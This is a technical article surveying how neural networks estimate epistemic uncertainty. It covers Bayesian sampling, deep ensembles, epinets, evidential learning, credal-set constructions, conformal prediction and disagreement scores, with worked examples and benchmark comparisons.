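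The last column shows that the closest thing to exact Bayesian inference was the least accurate method on distorted images, which surprised Izmailov and colleagues. Izmailov and other co-authors later gave an explanation that is easiest to see with a pixel that is black in every training image. The weights attached to that pixel never affect the training loss, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and each sampled network has random values there. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks those weights towards zero. When noise makes the pixel brighter, the sampled networks' scores change by random amounts, while the ordinary network's scores are largely unaffected.

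This makes the averaged prediction worse, but it should also make the samples disagree more, which is useful for a warning signal. A method that classifies distorted images poorly can therefore still be good at flagging unfamiliar ones. HMC did slightly better than the deep ensemble at separating CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.853. But that test scored images by the confidence of the averaged prediction, so it did not measure disagreement directly.

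Sampling now takes much less computation. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) argues that it is practical for mid-sized networks if each run starts from a trained member of a deep ensemble. Sampling then takes about as long as the initial training. The paper cites a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for which sampling raised the average log-probability of the correct class to −0.26, from −0.30 with a deep ensemble. Prediction remains the main obstacle, since running every stored sample can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as running one network. The paper proposes compressing the samples into a smaller set, which is still an open research problem.

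### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that deep ensembles approximate the Bayesian average better than many methods that are called Bayesian. In their view, the goal is to approximate the predictive integral with a small number of networks, and a few networks from different regions of weight space cover more of the functions that fit the data than many networks near one solution. The HMC comparison supports their argument, at least for one small architecture.

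Critics object that ensemble training does not ensure that members appear in proportion to the posterior. Suppose there are two regions of good solutions, and one holds 90% of the posterior probability because it is much wider. If training from random starts reaches each region half the time, adding members will bring the ensemble's split closer to 50/50 rather than 90/10. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, accepts this criticism, citing Wild and colleagues (2023). He also shows that the distribution of ensemble members does match the posterior when a network has one hidden layer of exactly the right size and unlimited training data. In that case no uncertainty about the function remains, so the match is little help with unfamiliar inputs.

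Disagreement within an ensemble does not always match Bayesian uncertainty. When a straight line is fitted to three noisy points, the squared loss has a single minimum, so every ensemble member learns the same line. The Bayesian posterior still contains many lines, which spread farther apart away from the points.

A practical compromise that both sides can accept is to sample around each ensemble member, as Sommer and Rügamer recommend, or to fit a SWAG Gaussian around each, a method called MultiSWAG. Either method keeps the ensemble's separate starting points and adds the local uncertainty that an ordinary ensemble lacks.

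### Randomized priors and epistemic networks

Ian Osband and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2018, called randomized prior functions. Each member predicts the sum f_k(x) + p_k(x), where p_k is a network with fixed random weights and f_k is a network trained so that the sum fits the data. On familiar inputs, f_k learns to cancel the contribution of p_k. Training does not require this on other inputs, where the members' predictions can differ because their random networks differ.

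For linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this gives exact posterior samples. Take the model y = wx with a standard normal prior on w, a noise variance of 1 and one observation, y = 1 at x = 1. The posterior for w has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/2. To train one member, draw a fixed prior weight a from the standard normal distribution and add fresh standard normal noise to the observation, giving y′. Then choose the trainable weight b to minimize

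(y′ − a − b)² + b²

The solution is b = (y′ − a) / 2, so the member's total weight is a + b = (y′ + a) / 2. Across members, this weight has mean 1/2 and variance (1 + 1) / 4 = 1/2, the values given by Bayes' rule. With no observation, b would be zero and each member would keep its prior weight.

Deep networks have no such guarantee. The trainable part also extrapolates, and it may keep cancelling the random part far from the data. On input C, the members will differ only if the obstacle changes their two parts in ways that do not cancel. But the method does provide a source of disagreement between members that doesn't depend on where training stopped.

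Running many such members takes a lot of compute. Osband and colleagues later described a broader class, epistemic neural networks, which take a random index z along with the input. In an ordinary ensemble, z picks the member. Their *epinet* is a small network that takes z and the internal features of a large base network, and adds its output to the base network's scores. The epinet has a trainable part and a fixed random part, as above. Changing z gives a different prediction without rerunning the base network. Users can also attach an epinet to a large pretrained model.

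Osband and colleagues judged networks with epinets on joint predictions, the probabilities of several labels at once. In the vehicle example, inputs A and B both have an average obstacle probability of 0.50. If the probability is known to be 0.50, two frames of the same kind both contain obstacles with probability 0.25. If it is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.50 or 0.95, the answer is (0.0025 + 0.25 + 0.9025) / 3, or about 0.39. The joint prediction therefore reflects uncertainty about the obstacle probability, while the prediction for a single frame is 0.50 in either case. Osband and colleagues reported that networks with epinets made better joint predictions than ensembles of a hundred or more members, with far less computation.

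### The prior over functions

Even samples from the exact posterior can agree on unfamiliar inputs. If the prior allows only straight lines through the origin, one noiseless observation at x = 1 fixes the slope, so every sample gives the same prediction at x = 1,000. A different prior might assume only that nearby inputs have similar outputs. One common version is a Gaussian process with a prior variance of 1 at every point, in which a noiseless observation at distance d leaves a variance of 1 − exp(−d²). The variance is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and almost exactly 1 at 3. Both models apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same data, but only the second model's uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

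Francesco D'Angelo and Christian Henning made this argument about neural networks in 2021. They studied very wide networks, which behave like Gaussian processes, and found that common architectures do not necessarily produce a variance that grows with distance from the training data. They also noted that a prior that lets a network extrapolate well may do so by making it confident outside the training data, where it should be uncertain if its uncertainty is to serve as a warning.

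Practitioners seldom choose a prior over functions directly. They usually place a broad Gaussian on the weights, and the architecture turns it into a prior over functions. Izmailov and colleagues stress that a vague prior over weights need not be vague over functions. In their tests, changing the width or shape of the weight prior within a broad range had little effect on performance, while the choice of architecture clearly mattered.

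Researchers had begun to doubt simple Gaussian priors after Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found that Bayesian networks predicted better with an artificially sharpened posterior. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of that effect to data augmentation (training on altered copies of images), which does not fit neatly into Bayes' rule. Sommer and Rügamer also defend these priors, citing strong recent results. This evidence concerns predictive performance, so it does not answer D'Angelo and Henning's objection, which is about behaviour where there are no data.

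### Weight uncertainty that never reaches the prediction

The posterior over weights can also be wide when every prediction is completely certain. One reason is the swapping of hidden units mentioned earlier. Rügamer studies another, which appears when a network has more units than it needs.

A ReLU unit with input weight u and output weight v contributes v · max(ux, 0) to the output. Two units can replace it, one with both weights multiplied by √c and the other with both multiplied by √(1 − c), where c is between 0 and 1. They contribute c and 1 − c times the original amount, so the output is the same for every c and no amount of data can determine c. The sum of the squared weights is also the same, so a Gaussian prior does not favour any particular c.

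Rügamer tested the theory on 64 to 16,384 examples from a known network with five hidden units. The fitted networks had up to eight times as many units as the known one. When the fitted network was the correct size, its predictions converged on the true function as the number of examples grew, while the total variance of the weights across equivalent solutions stayed constant. In larger networks, the sampled shares closely followed the predicted distribution.

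He counts this remaining variance as epistemic uncertainty. It falls outside the definition used here, since it leaves no doubt about the probability of any outcome. It is also the same for every input, so it cannot identify an unfamiliar one. Warning signals should therefore come from comparing outputs rather than weights. The variance still matters for methods that use the weights directly. Rügamer shows that it can distort estimates of which weights a network should preserve when it learns a new task.

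### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning is meant to produce a second-order distribution from one network in a single pass. The network outputs a positive number α_k for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) describes the α values as pseudo-counts, or imaginary observations of each class. The average probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the α values. With two classes, α values of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give an average probability of 0.50, but the standard deviation is about 0.29 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Ideally, the network would output small counts for unfamiliar inputs.

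The difficulty lies in teaching it the right total, since no data set records the correct amount of ignorance. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman showed in 2022 that minimizing a loss on ordinary labels does not reward honest second-order predictions. A common loss draws probabilities p from the predicted distribution Q and averages their log-loss. For an input with label frequencies f_k, this gives

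E_Q[−Σ f_k log p_k]

The average is smallest when Q puts all its weight on the single best list of probabilities, p_k = f_k. If two of three similar frames contained an obstacle, the best Q therefore puts all its weight on a probability of 2/3, just as it would if 2,000 of 3,000 did. Applying the loss to the mean of Q does not help, because every distribution with the same mean then gets the same score.

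Any loss that compares Q with a single toss has the same problem. The coin known to be fair and the coin whose bias could equally be anything from 0 to 1 both give heads with probability 1/2 on one toss. For every Q, the expected loss is therefore the same for both coins, so the loss cannot favor a different Q for each. Pairs of tosses from the same coin would reveal the difference, which is why joint predictions are more informative, but most data sets have only one label per input.

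Developers usually add a penalty that pulls Q towards the uniform distribution. If the penalty is λ times the divergence KL(Q ‖ uniform) for each example, the best Q for the loss above is a Dirichlet distribution with

α_k = 1 + f_k / λ

The total count does not depend on the number of examples. With two classes and λ = 0.01, it is 102 whether there were three frames or three thousand. By choosing λ, the developer has in effect chosen the amount of epistemic uncertainty. Setting λ to one divided by the number of similar frames would recover the Bayesian answer, but for a real network nobody knows how many frames are similar enough to count. Neither the loss nor the penalty applies on inputs far from the training data, so the counts there depend on how the network extrapolates.

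Jürgens and colleagues (2024) compared evidential methods with a reference, which they built by repeatedly drawing new training sets from a known source, training an ordinary model on each, and recording how much predictions varied across the models. The evidential distributions did not reproduce that variation faithfully. Jürgens and colleagues concluded that the resulting uncertainty is meaningful at most in relative terms. It may rank one input above another, but its absolute size is not reliable.

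That can still be defended, because a detector of unfamiliar inputs only needs to rank inputs by familiarity. Another response is to get the counts from a source other than the loss. In the method that Caprio and colleagues adopt from Charpentier and colleagues (2020), a network compresses the input into a short list of features, and a second model estimates how common such features are in each class. The count for a class is this estimate, a probability density, multiplied by the number of training examples in the class. An unfamiliar input then gets low counts by design, provided the compression has not made its features look ordinary.

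Caprio and colleagues also do not treat the Dirichlet distribution as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. They use it only to calculate class probabilities, then train several models from different random seeds and treat the range of their predictions as the epistemic uncertainty. This avoids the objection of Bengs and colleagues, but gives up the single pass that made evidential learning attractive.

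## Building a credal set of predictions

A credal set does not weight the distributions it contains, so the main decision in building one is which distributions are plausible enough to include. The first credal classifiers based this on counts of examples.

### Counting with a set of priors

The model that Walley applied to the bag of marbles is called the imprecise Dirichlet model. It uses every Dirichlet prior whose pseudo-counts add up to a fixed total s. Suppose class k accounts for n_k of N observations, and a prior gives it a share t_k of the pseudo-counts. The average probability of the class after the data is then

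(n_k + s t_k) / (N + s)

As t_k varies between 0 and 1, this estimate runs from n_k / (N + s) to (n_k + s) / (N + s). With s = 2, three successes in four trials give an interval from 0.50 to 0.83, thirty in forty give 0.71 to 0.76, and 300 in 400 give 0.746 to 0.751. The width is s / (N + s), so it shrinks with more data and grows with s. Walley suggested setting s to 1 or 2. With s = 1, the first interval would be 0.60 to 0.80.

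In 2002, Marco Zaffalon used this model to build the naive credal classifier, an extension of naive Bayes. Naive Bayes treats the features of an input as independent within each class and multiplies the class's frequency by the frequency of each feature value in that class. Zaffalon replaced each of these frequencies with a range from Walley's model. Suppose the vehicle records only the weather, and three of the four snowy training frames contained an obstacle. For a new snowy frame, the interval is again 3/6 to 5/6. An unfamiliar feature value gives a wide interval because its count is zero. If no training frame was snowy, for example, the interval is 0 to 1.

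This can be excessive when there are many features. If one feature value never occurred with "obstacle" in training, the lower probability of an obstacle is 0, however strongly the other features indicate one.

The interval measures how much the answer depends on the prior, so it is not a confidence interval for the true probability. For a fair coin and s = 2, the chance that it contains 1/2 is 87.5% after four tosses but only about 12% after 400, because its width shrinks in proportion to 1/N while the random error in the observed frequency shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, note that early credal classifiers of this kind come with no formal guarantee.

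Counting does not work for neural networks because no two camera frames are identical, so the plausible distributions have to come from trained models.

### Mixtures or intervals

There are two common ways to turn an ensemble's predictions into a credal set. The convex hull contains every weighted average of the members' predictions. The interval set, already used for the vehicle, contains every distribution whose probability for each class lies between the members' lowest and highest. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues recommend the interval set in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2025). They call their method a wrapper because it needs no new training and works with any existing ensemble or sampled Bayesian network.

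Their example has three weather forecasters who disagree.

| | Rain | Sun | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Member 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Lowest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Highest | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The distribution (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) is inside all three intervals, but no mixture of the members produces it. Only member 2 gives rain a probability as low as 0.1, so a mixture with that value must consist of member 2 alone, which gives sun 0.2 rather than 0.6. In this example, the interval set covers 36% more area than the hull. With only two classes, the interval set and the hull are the same.

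The reasons for including these extra distributions are mostly practical. Wang and colleagues argue that the hull takes too much computation when there are many classes, because their method requires a lower probability for every subset of the classes. But Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, avoided that step by searching over the mixture weights. For the largest possible ten-class set, finding the highest entropy (a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability) took about 0.07 seconds with the hull and 0.03 with intervals.

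An application often needs one distribution as well as a set. The credal wrapper picks the distribution in which each probability lies the same fraction of the way up its interval. In the weather example, the lower limits add up to 0.4 and the widths to 1.6. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the fraction is 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375. This gives (0.325, 0.2875, 0.3875), compared with an ordinary average of (0.333, 0.300, 0.367).

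In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of five ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. They scored each image by the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in its interval set, and compared this score with the usual entropy-based measure of disagreement among the same networks. The AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers rose from 0.896 with the usual measure to 0.938 with the interval score. On ImageNet, with unfamiliar photographs chosen to be difficult, it rose only from 0.657 to 0.662. Because the two methods differ in how they score uncertainty as well as in whether they use sets, these gains do not show that sets are better than distributions.

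For ensembles of another architecture, VGG16, the single prediction reduced the calibration error on distorted images from 0.314 to 0.200 but raised it on ordinary images from 0.015 to 0.033.

One extreme member can stretch either kind of set. To limit this, Nguyen, Zhang and Destercke proposed credal ensembling in 2025, which discards a chosen share of the members farthest from the average and takes the hull of the rest. When Löhr and colleagues tested it with 20 members, discarding made detection worse, so the outlying predictions evidently contained some useful information. The AUROC for house numbers was 0.955 with every member included and 0.944 with 60% of them discarded.

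### Models that fit almost as well

Ensemble members are all trained to fit the data as well as possible, so their predictions may cover only a small part of the predictions that are plausible given the data. Löhr and colleagues instead measure a model's plausibility by its relative likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the training labels divided by the probability that the best-fitting model gives to them. The credal set contains the predictions of every model whose relative likelihood is at least a chosen threshold α.

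For example, if a coin lands heads in six of ten tosses, the best-fitting probability of heads is 0.6, and 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82. The set therefore includes 0.5 at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. With 60 heads in 100 tosses, the relative likelihood of 0.5 falls to 0.13. Like Walley's set, this one narrows as data accumulate, but it does not require a prior.

Nobody can search all the settings of a neural network, so Löhr and colleagues train a limited number of members in four steps:

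1. Train one network normally and treat it as the best-fitting model.
2. Give each further member a target relative likelihood, with the targets spread evenly between α and 1.
3. Start each member with near-certainty in one class, using a different class for different members, by adding 100 to that class's score.
4. Train each member until it reaches its target, then stop.

The unusual starting point makes the initial credal set as large as possible, and training then shrinks it. In an ordinary ensemble, every member starts by assigning nearly equal probabilities to all classes, so the initial set is small and wrongly suggests low epistemic uncertainty before any training.

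The threshold cannot have been applied exactly as defined. A relative likelihood of 0.2 allows the total log-loss over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to be at most 1.6 above the best network's, and misclassifying three images that the best network gets right with near-certainty would raise it by more than that. Yet with α = 0.2, one member classified only 49% of the test images correctly. The training must have applied the threshold to something closer to an average per image, which weakens the link to the statistical theory.

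Testing the sets requires inputs whose true class probabilities are roughly known, so Löhr and colleagues used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They treated the share of people choosing each answer as the true distribution. With 20 members and α = 0.2, the sets contained the true distribution for 85% of the sentence pairs, with an average interval width of 0.69. With α = 0.8, they contained it for 41%, with an average width of 0.37. The credal wrapper's sets, which don't depend on a threshold like α, contained it for 45%, with an average width of 0.39.

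### Shifting the scores of one model

Training 20 networks is impractical when each one is very large. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr et al., 2026) keeps the relative-likelihood threshold but uses only one trained model. The method adds the same number t to the score of one class on every training example, and finds how far t can move in each direction before the relative likelihood drops below α. Applying these two extreme shifts to a new input gives the lower and upper probability of that class. The method then repeats this for the other classes.

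Suppose the vehicle's training data consist of ten similar frames, three of which contain obstacles, and the network gives each frame a 0.30 probability of containing one. With α = 0.5, t can range from about −0.87 to 0.78, so the interval for these frames is 0.15 to 0.48. If 300 of 1,000 frames contained obstacles, the interval would be 0.28 to 0.32.

For an input to which the original model gives class k a probability p_k, the shifted probability is

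p_k e^t / (p_k e^t + 1 − p_k)

The limits on t are the same for every input, so the interval depends only on p_k. With the shifts from the ten frames, a prediction of 0.50 becomes an interval from 0.30 to 0.69, and a prediction of 0.01 becomes one from 0.004 to 0.022. The fog in input A therefore gets a wide interval even if the 0.50 is correct, and the unknown obstacle in input C gets a narrow one. The credal set adds no information about unfamiliarity beyond what is already in the model's probabilities.

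Decalibration takes less computation than the ensemble methods, which need several networks, for example ten. Hofman and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that its sets offered a better trade-off between containing the truth and staying small than the credal wrapper's did. The ensemble methods were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. Decalibration also works with models that few users could retrain, such as CLIP, which matches images with text, and TabPFN, which makes predictions for tables of data.

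### A set of Bayesian priors

Credal Bayesian deep learning, which Michele Caprio and colleagues published in 2024, applies Walley's idea of using many priors. It trains a Bayesian neural network for each of several priors over the weights, usually by variational inference. It then samples predictions from the posteriors and takes the convex hull of those predictions.

If the weight in the earlier one-weight model, y = wx, has a normal prior with mean m and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1, then after n observations of y = 1 at x = 1 the posterior mean of w is (n + m) / (n + 1). If m can be anything from −1 to 1, this mean is between 0 and 1 after one observation, so the average prediction at x = 10 is between 0 and 10. After nine observations, that prediction is between 8 and 10. In this model, the set of predictions is wider far from the data and shrinks as observations accumulate.

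For deep networks, the result depends on which priors the developer includes, and varying the means and variances of the weights may not change the functions much. The method also requires a lot of computation, comparable to an ensemble of Bayesian networks. Caprio and colleagues tested it on predicting the motion of vehicles and controlling an artificial pancreas, and reported better results than with an ordinary ensemble of Bayesian networks.

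Löhr and colleagues had to rebuild the method without the original code. They drew the priors' means from −1 to 1 and their standard deviations from 0.1 to 2. Their version detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.957 for the credal wrapper, but different priors might have raised its AUROC.

### Networks trained to produce sets

All the methods above start with networks that output single distributions. In Credal Deep Ensembles, which Kaizheng Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, each network has two outputs per class, one for the lower probability and one for the upper. If l_i and u_i are the lower and upper probabilities of the correct class for example i, the loss for a batch of N examples is

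(1/N) Σ −log u_i + (1/(δN)) Σ_hard −log l_i

The first sum covers the whole batch, while the second covers only the fraction δ (usually half) of examples with the highest losses. This trains the upper probability as if future data will resemble the training data, and the lower probability as if future data will be harder. Each member predicts its own interval, and the ensemble averages the bounds, so adding members does not systematically widen the set.

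Wang and colleagues tested the networks on pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections, such as CIFAR-10 and house numbers. They reported higher accuracy, better calibration and better detection of unfamiliar images than with ordinary deep ensembles. But both terms of the loss reward a higher probability for the correct class, and neither rewards a gap between the bounds. When Löhr and colleagues trained these networks on CIFAR-10, the average interval was only 0.001 wide.

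#### Assuming different amounts of shift

In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement among members trained in the same way mostly reflects the randomness of training. Their method, CreDRO, assumes a different amount of change between the training and test data for each member. Member i minimizes the average loss on only the hardest fraction δ_i of each batch. This is the same as minimizing the highest average loss that any reweighting can produce when no example gets more than 1/δ_i times its normal weight.

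With five members and the default settings, the members learn from the hardest 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100% of each batch. In a batch of 128 images, the first member learns from the hardest 64 and the last from all of them. Each member is an ordinary network that predicts one probability per class, and the lowest and highest predictions for each class across the members form an interval set.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Their method's AUROC was 0.974 for house numbers and 0.927 for photographs of places, compared with 0.948 and 0.900 for an ordinary deep ensemble. For CIFAR-100, which contains similar images from other classes, the ordinary ensemble scored 0.906. The new training raised this to 0.916 with the usual measure of disagreement, and the interval set with its own measure raised it to 0.925. About half of the gain on CIFAR-100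 therefore came from the new training.

When both kinds of set were built from the same 20 members, the interval set scored slightly higher on all five unfamiliar collections, for example 0.974 against 0.972 on house numbers. It includes distributions that no mixture of the members could produce, but these did not lower its scores here, because the set widened more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

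A second test used images of lymph-node tissue from five medical centres. Wang and colleagues trained the networks on images from three centres that used one brand of scanner, and tested them on images from two that used other brands. When they removed the images with the highest uncertainty, accuracy on the rest rose most with CreDRO. It fell with Credal Deep Ensembles, so the uncertainty scores from that method were misleading on this task.

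CreDRO emphasizes the hardest training examples, but some of these may simply have wrong labels. To test whether this is a problem, Wang and colleagues corrupted 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels. The AUROC for house numbers was 0.889 with CreDRO, 0.838 when they emphasized random examples instead, and 0.837 with the credal wrapper.

It is less clear whether the different assumptions about shift explain the improvement. Changing the smallest fraction from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly affected detection, even though at 0.9 every member trains on at least about nine tenths of each batch. Wang and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the size of the assumed shift matters little.

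#### Probability for groups of classes

A random-set network, which Shireen Manchingal and colleagues described in 2025, can assign probability to a group of classes without dividing it among them. If it gives 0.5 to rain, 0.2 to sun and 0.3 to "rain or cloud", the lower probability of rain is 0.5 and the upper is 0.8, because the undivided 0.3 might all belong to rain. The probability of cloud is between 0 and 0.3. Ten classes can form 1,023 groups, so the method first selects a smaller number that seem relevant.

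For each selected group, the training target is 1 if the group contains the correct class and 0 otherwise. As with evidential learning, the weakness is that the outputs with the lowest loss don't depend on the amount of data. If 70% of similar inputs are labelled "rain" and 30% "cloud", those outputs are 0.7 for rain, 0.3 for cloud and 1 for "rain or cloud", whether there were ten examples or ten thousand. The values for rain and cloud already add up to 1, so no belief is left undivided between them. Manchingal and colleagues nevertheless reported better detection of unfamiliar images than with Bayesian and ensemble methods on several pairs of image collections, including CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

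#### Distilling an ensemble

Distillation trains one network to imitate an ensemble's outputs, so that a developer doesn't have to run every member for each prediction. Kaizheng Wang and colleagues applied this to credal sets in 2026. Their network learns to predict the ensemble's interval for each class, and they reported that it matched or beat several existing methods at detection with much less computation per prediction.

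The network learns to imitate the ensemble only on the inputs used for distillation. If these are ordinary training images, on which the members mostly agree, it has few examples of wide intervals to learn from. Distillation can also be sensitive to the learning-rate schedule. In the credal wrapper tests, an earlier method that distils an ensemble into a Dirichlet distribution detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.912 when trained with a special schedule, but only 0.566 with the simpler schedule used for the other methods.

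### Conformal credal sets

None of these constructions comes with a proven bound on how often the set contains the true distribution. Javanmardi and colleagues obtain one with conformal prediction, a general method that uses a model's past errors to decide how large its future sets should be. It requires examples labelled with class probabilities, such as the shares of many annotators who chose each class. For an error rate of 10%, the procedure is:

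1. Divide these examples into a training set and a calibration set of, say, 500.
2. Train a model to predict the class probabilities.
3. For each calibration example, measure the distance between the predicted and the labelled probabilities.
4. Sort the distances and take the 451st smallest as the radius.
5. For a new input, include every distribution closer to the prediction than this radius.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the first 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, although the sets will be larger.

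Javanmardi and colleagues tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, with 500 for calibration, 500 for testing and the rest for training. They repeated the experiment with ten random divisions of the data. On average, the sets contained the annotators' distribution at least as often as guaranteed.

The guarantee holds only on average over inputs, so a 90% rate could consist of 99% on easy inputs and 50% on hard ones. It also depends on the calibration data resembling the data in use (strictly, the examples must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information). An unfamiliar input breaks this assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds when the vehicle most needs it.

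The set may not get wider on unfamiliar inputs. The simplest distance, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and using it gives every input's set the same radius. With a radius of 0.20, input A gets an interval from 0.30 to 0.70. Input C gets one from 0 to 0.21, which is narrower only because probabilities cannot be negative. Javanmardi and colleagues also tried a model that predicts a Dirichlet distribution for each input, which lets the size of the set vary, but its size on unfamiliar inputs depends on how the model extrapolates.

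Another difficulty is that most data sets have only one label per example. If the true probabilities are 50/50, a single label records them as 100/0, which is a distance of 0.50 from a perfect prediction. Many such examples would make the radius very large. Even 100 annotators give only an estimate of the true probabilities, and the basic guarantee covers only that estimate. To cover the true probabilities, Javanmardi and colleagues have to assume a limit on the labelling error and enlarge the radius to match. In simulations, the sets usually contained the true distribution even with one label per example, and they shrank as the number of labels grew.

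Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) developed another conformal method in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They describe the broader problem of deriving a credal set from data without prior knowledge or assumptions as open.

### What determines the width

Unlike Walley's interval, which narrows with more data, an interval set can only widen as the ensemble gains members. Suppose the members' probabilities for one class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected gap between the lowest and the highest is about 0.12 with five members, 0.19 with 20 and 0.25 with 100. The gap grows even though the input and the training data stay the same, whereas the standard deviation would remain at about 0.05.

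Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if the members are samples from a distribution covering every possible prediction, the credal wrapper's set eventually grows to include every prediction as more are drawn, and the single prediction drawn from it becomes uniform. They reply that practitioners rarely use many samples, and that the wrapper still raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.872 to 0.894 when they drew 1,000 samples from a Bayesian network. They add that ensemble members are not samples from any distribution, but this is a weak reply because separate random starts are also random draws. The range of predictions may still level off if training never produces extreme ones.

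The growth can be useful for ranking inputs. With the credal wrapper, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.920 with three members to 0.958 with 25. But a width of 0.30 means something different with three members than with 25, so a developer who changes the number of members also has to reset any alarm threshold. Relative-likelihood sets depend less on the number of members. Löhr and colleagues found little change on ChaosNLI beyond about 20 members, because α limits how far the predictions can spread.

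They also compared several constructions on CIFAR-10, each with 20 members. About 50 people had labelled each test image, and the distribution of their labels was treated as the true one. The last column gives the AUROC for house numbers.

| Construction | Contains the true distribution | Average width | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 75% | 0.234 | 0.582 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.8 | 58% | 0.106 | 0.906 |
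| Relative likelihood, α = 1 | 50% | 0.050 | 0.948 |
| Credal wrapper | 45% | 0.037 | 0.957 |
| Convex hull of an ensemble | 0% | 0.037 | 0.955 |
| Credal Bayesian deep learning | 33% | 0.129 | 0.907 |
| Credal Deep Ensembles | 9% | 0.001 | 0.943 |

The set that contained the truth most often was little better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images. Lowering α adds poorly fitting models that disagree about ordinary images too, which hides the extra disagreement on unfamiliar ones. By contrast, Credal Deep Ensembles produced intervals that were too narrow to trust as probability ranges but still useful for ranking images. A developer therefore has to tune the set either to contain the truth or to detect unfamiliar images. The library *probly* (2026) uses decalibration with α = 0.5 in its main benchmark and α = 0.8 when choosing which examples to label next.

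Löhr and colleagues see this control as an advantage because α has a clear meaning and users can choose their own balance. Critics can answer that users cannot know which α is right without data on the true probabilities. The penalty in evidential learning has the same problem.

The low percentages are partly due to the test. If 90% of people would call an image a cat, the share who do so among 50 annotators has a standard error of about 0.04, which is more than the average width of the wrapper's intervals. A set could therefore contain the true probabilities but not the recorded ones. The hull contains the recorded probabilities only if some mixture of the members matches all ten at once, so its result of zero is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

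A more constructive reply is to accept that the credal set may be wrong and add a guarantee about the final answer. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls a credal set valid if it contains the true label distribution. It derives sets of class labels from credal sets, including those built from ensembles, and uses a conformal calibration step to ensure that these label sets contain the correct label at the guaranteed rate. The calibration step needs only ordinary labels, but the guarantee again holds only for inputs that resemble the calibration data.

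## Measuring disagreement and separating ignorance from noise

To raise an alarm, a system has to reduce the members' predictions, or the credal set built from them, to one score per input. Any sensible disagreement score is zero on input A, where all three members gave an obstacle a probability of 0.50, and well above zero on input B, where they gave 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95. Many formulas meet both conditions, but they can rank other inputs differently. Practitioners also want to know whether more data would lower the score, which is much harder to establish.

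### Scores for a second-order distribution

The most common measure uses entropy. For a list of class probabilities p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

It is zero if one class is certain and one bit if two classes are equally likely. Let q_1 to q_M be the members' predictions and q̄ their average. Then

mutual information = H(q̄) − (H(q_1) + … + H(q_M)) / M

On input B, the average prediction of 0.50 has an entropy of 1 bit. The members' own entropies are 0.29, 1 and 0.29 bits, which average 0.52. The difference, 0.48 bits, is the mutual information. On input A, the entropy of the average prediction and the average of the members' entropies are both 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. Practitioners usually call the first quantity total uncertainty, the second aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty. The mutual information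 is also the expected number of bits someone would learn about the outcome by being told which member is right.

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes label-wise variance, which is the variance of the members' probabilities for each class, summed over the classes. On input B it is 0.27, the same figure we got from splitting the Brier score.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the predictions would have to move, on average, to become identical:

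(1/M) × min over r of (d(q_1, r) + … + d(q_M, r))

Here r can be any distribution over the classes, and d is the total variation distance. With two classes, the best r is the median prediction. The median for input B is 0.50, so the score is (0.45 + 0 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.30. In their comparison of sets with distributions, Wang and colleagues do not divide by M, so they would get 0.90. This does not affect the ranking of inputs as long as the number of members stays the same.

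### Scores for a credal set

The entropy difference is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest. On input B, the set runs from 0.05 to 0.95. The highest entropy is 1 bit (at 0.50) and the lowest is 0.29 bits, so the difference is 0.71 bits.

Maximum mean imprecision is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event. With two classes, this is the width of the interval, which is 0.90 for input B.

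The generalized Hartley measure first divides the probability among groups of classes. Each group S receives a mass m(S), which is its lower probability minus the masses of all the smaller groups inside it. The score is then

Σ m(S) log₂ |S|

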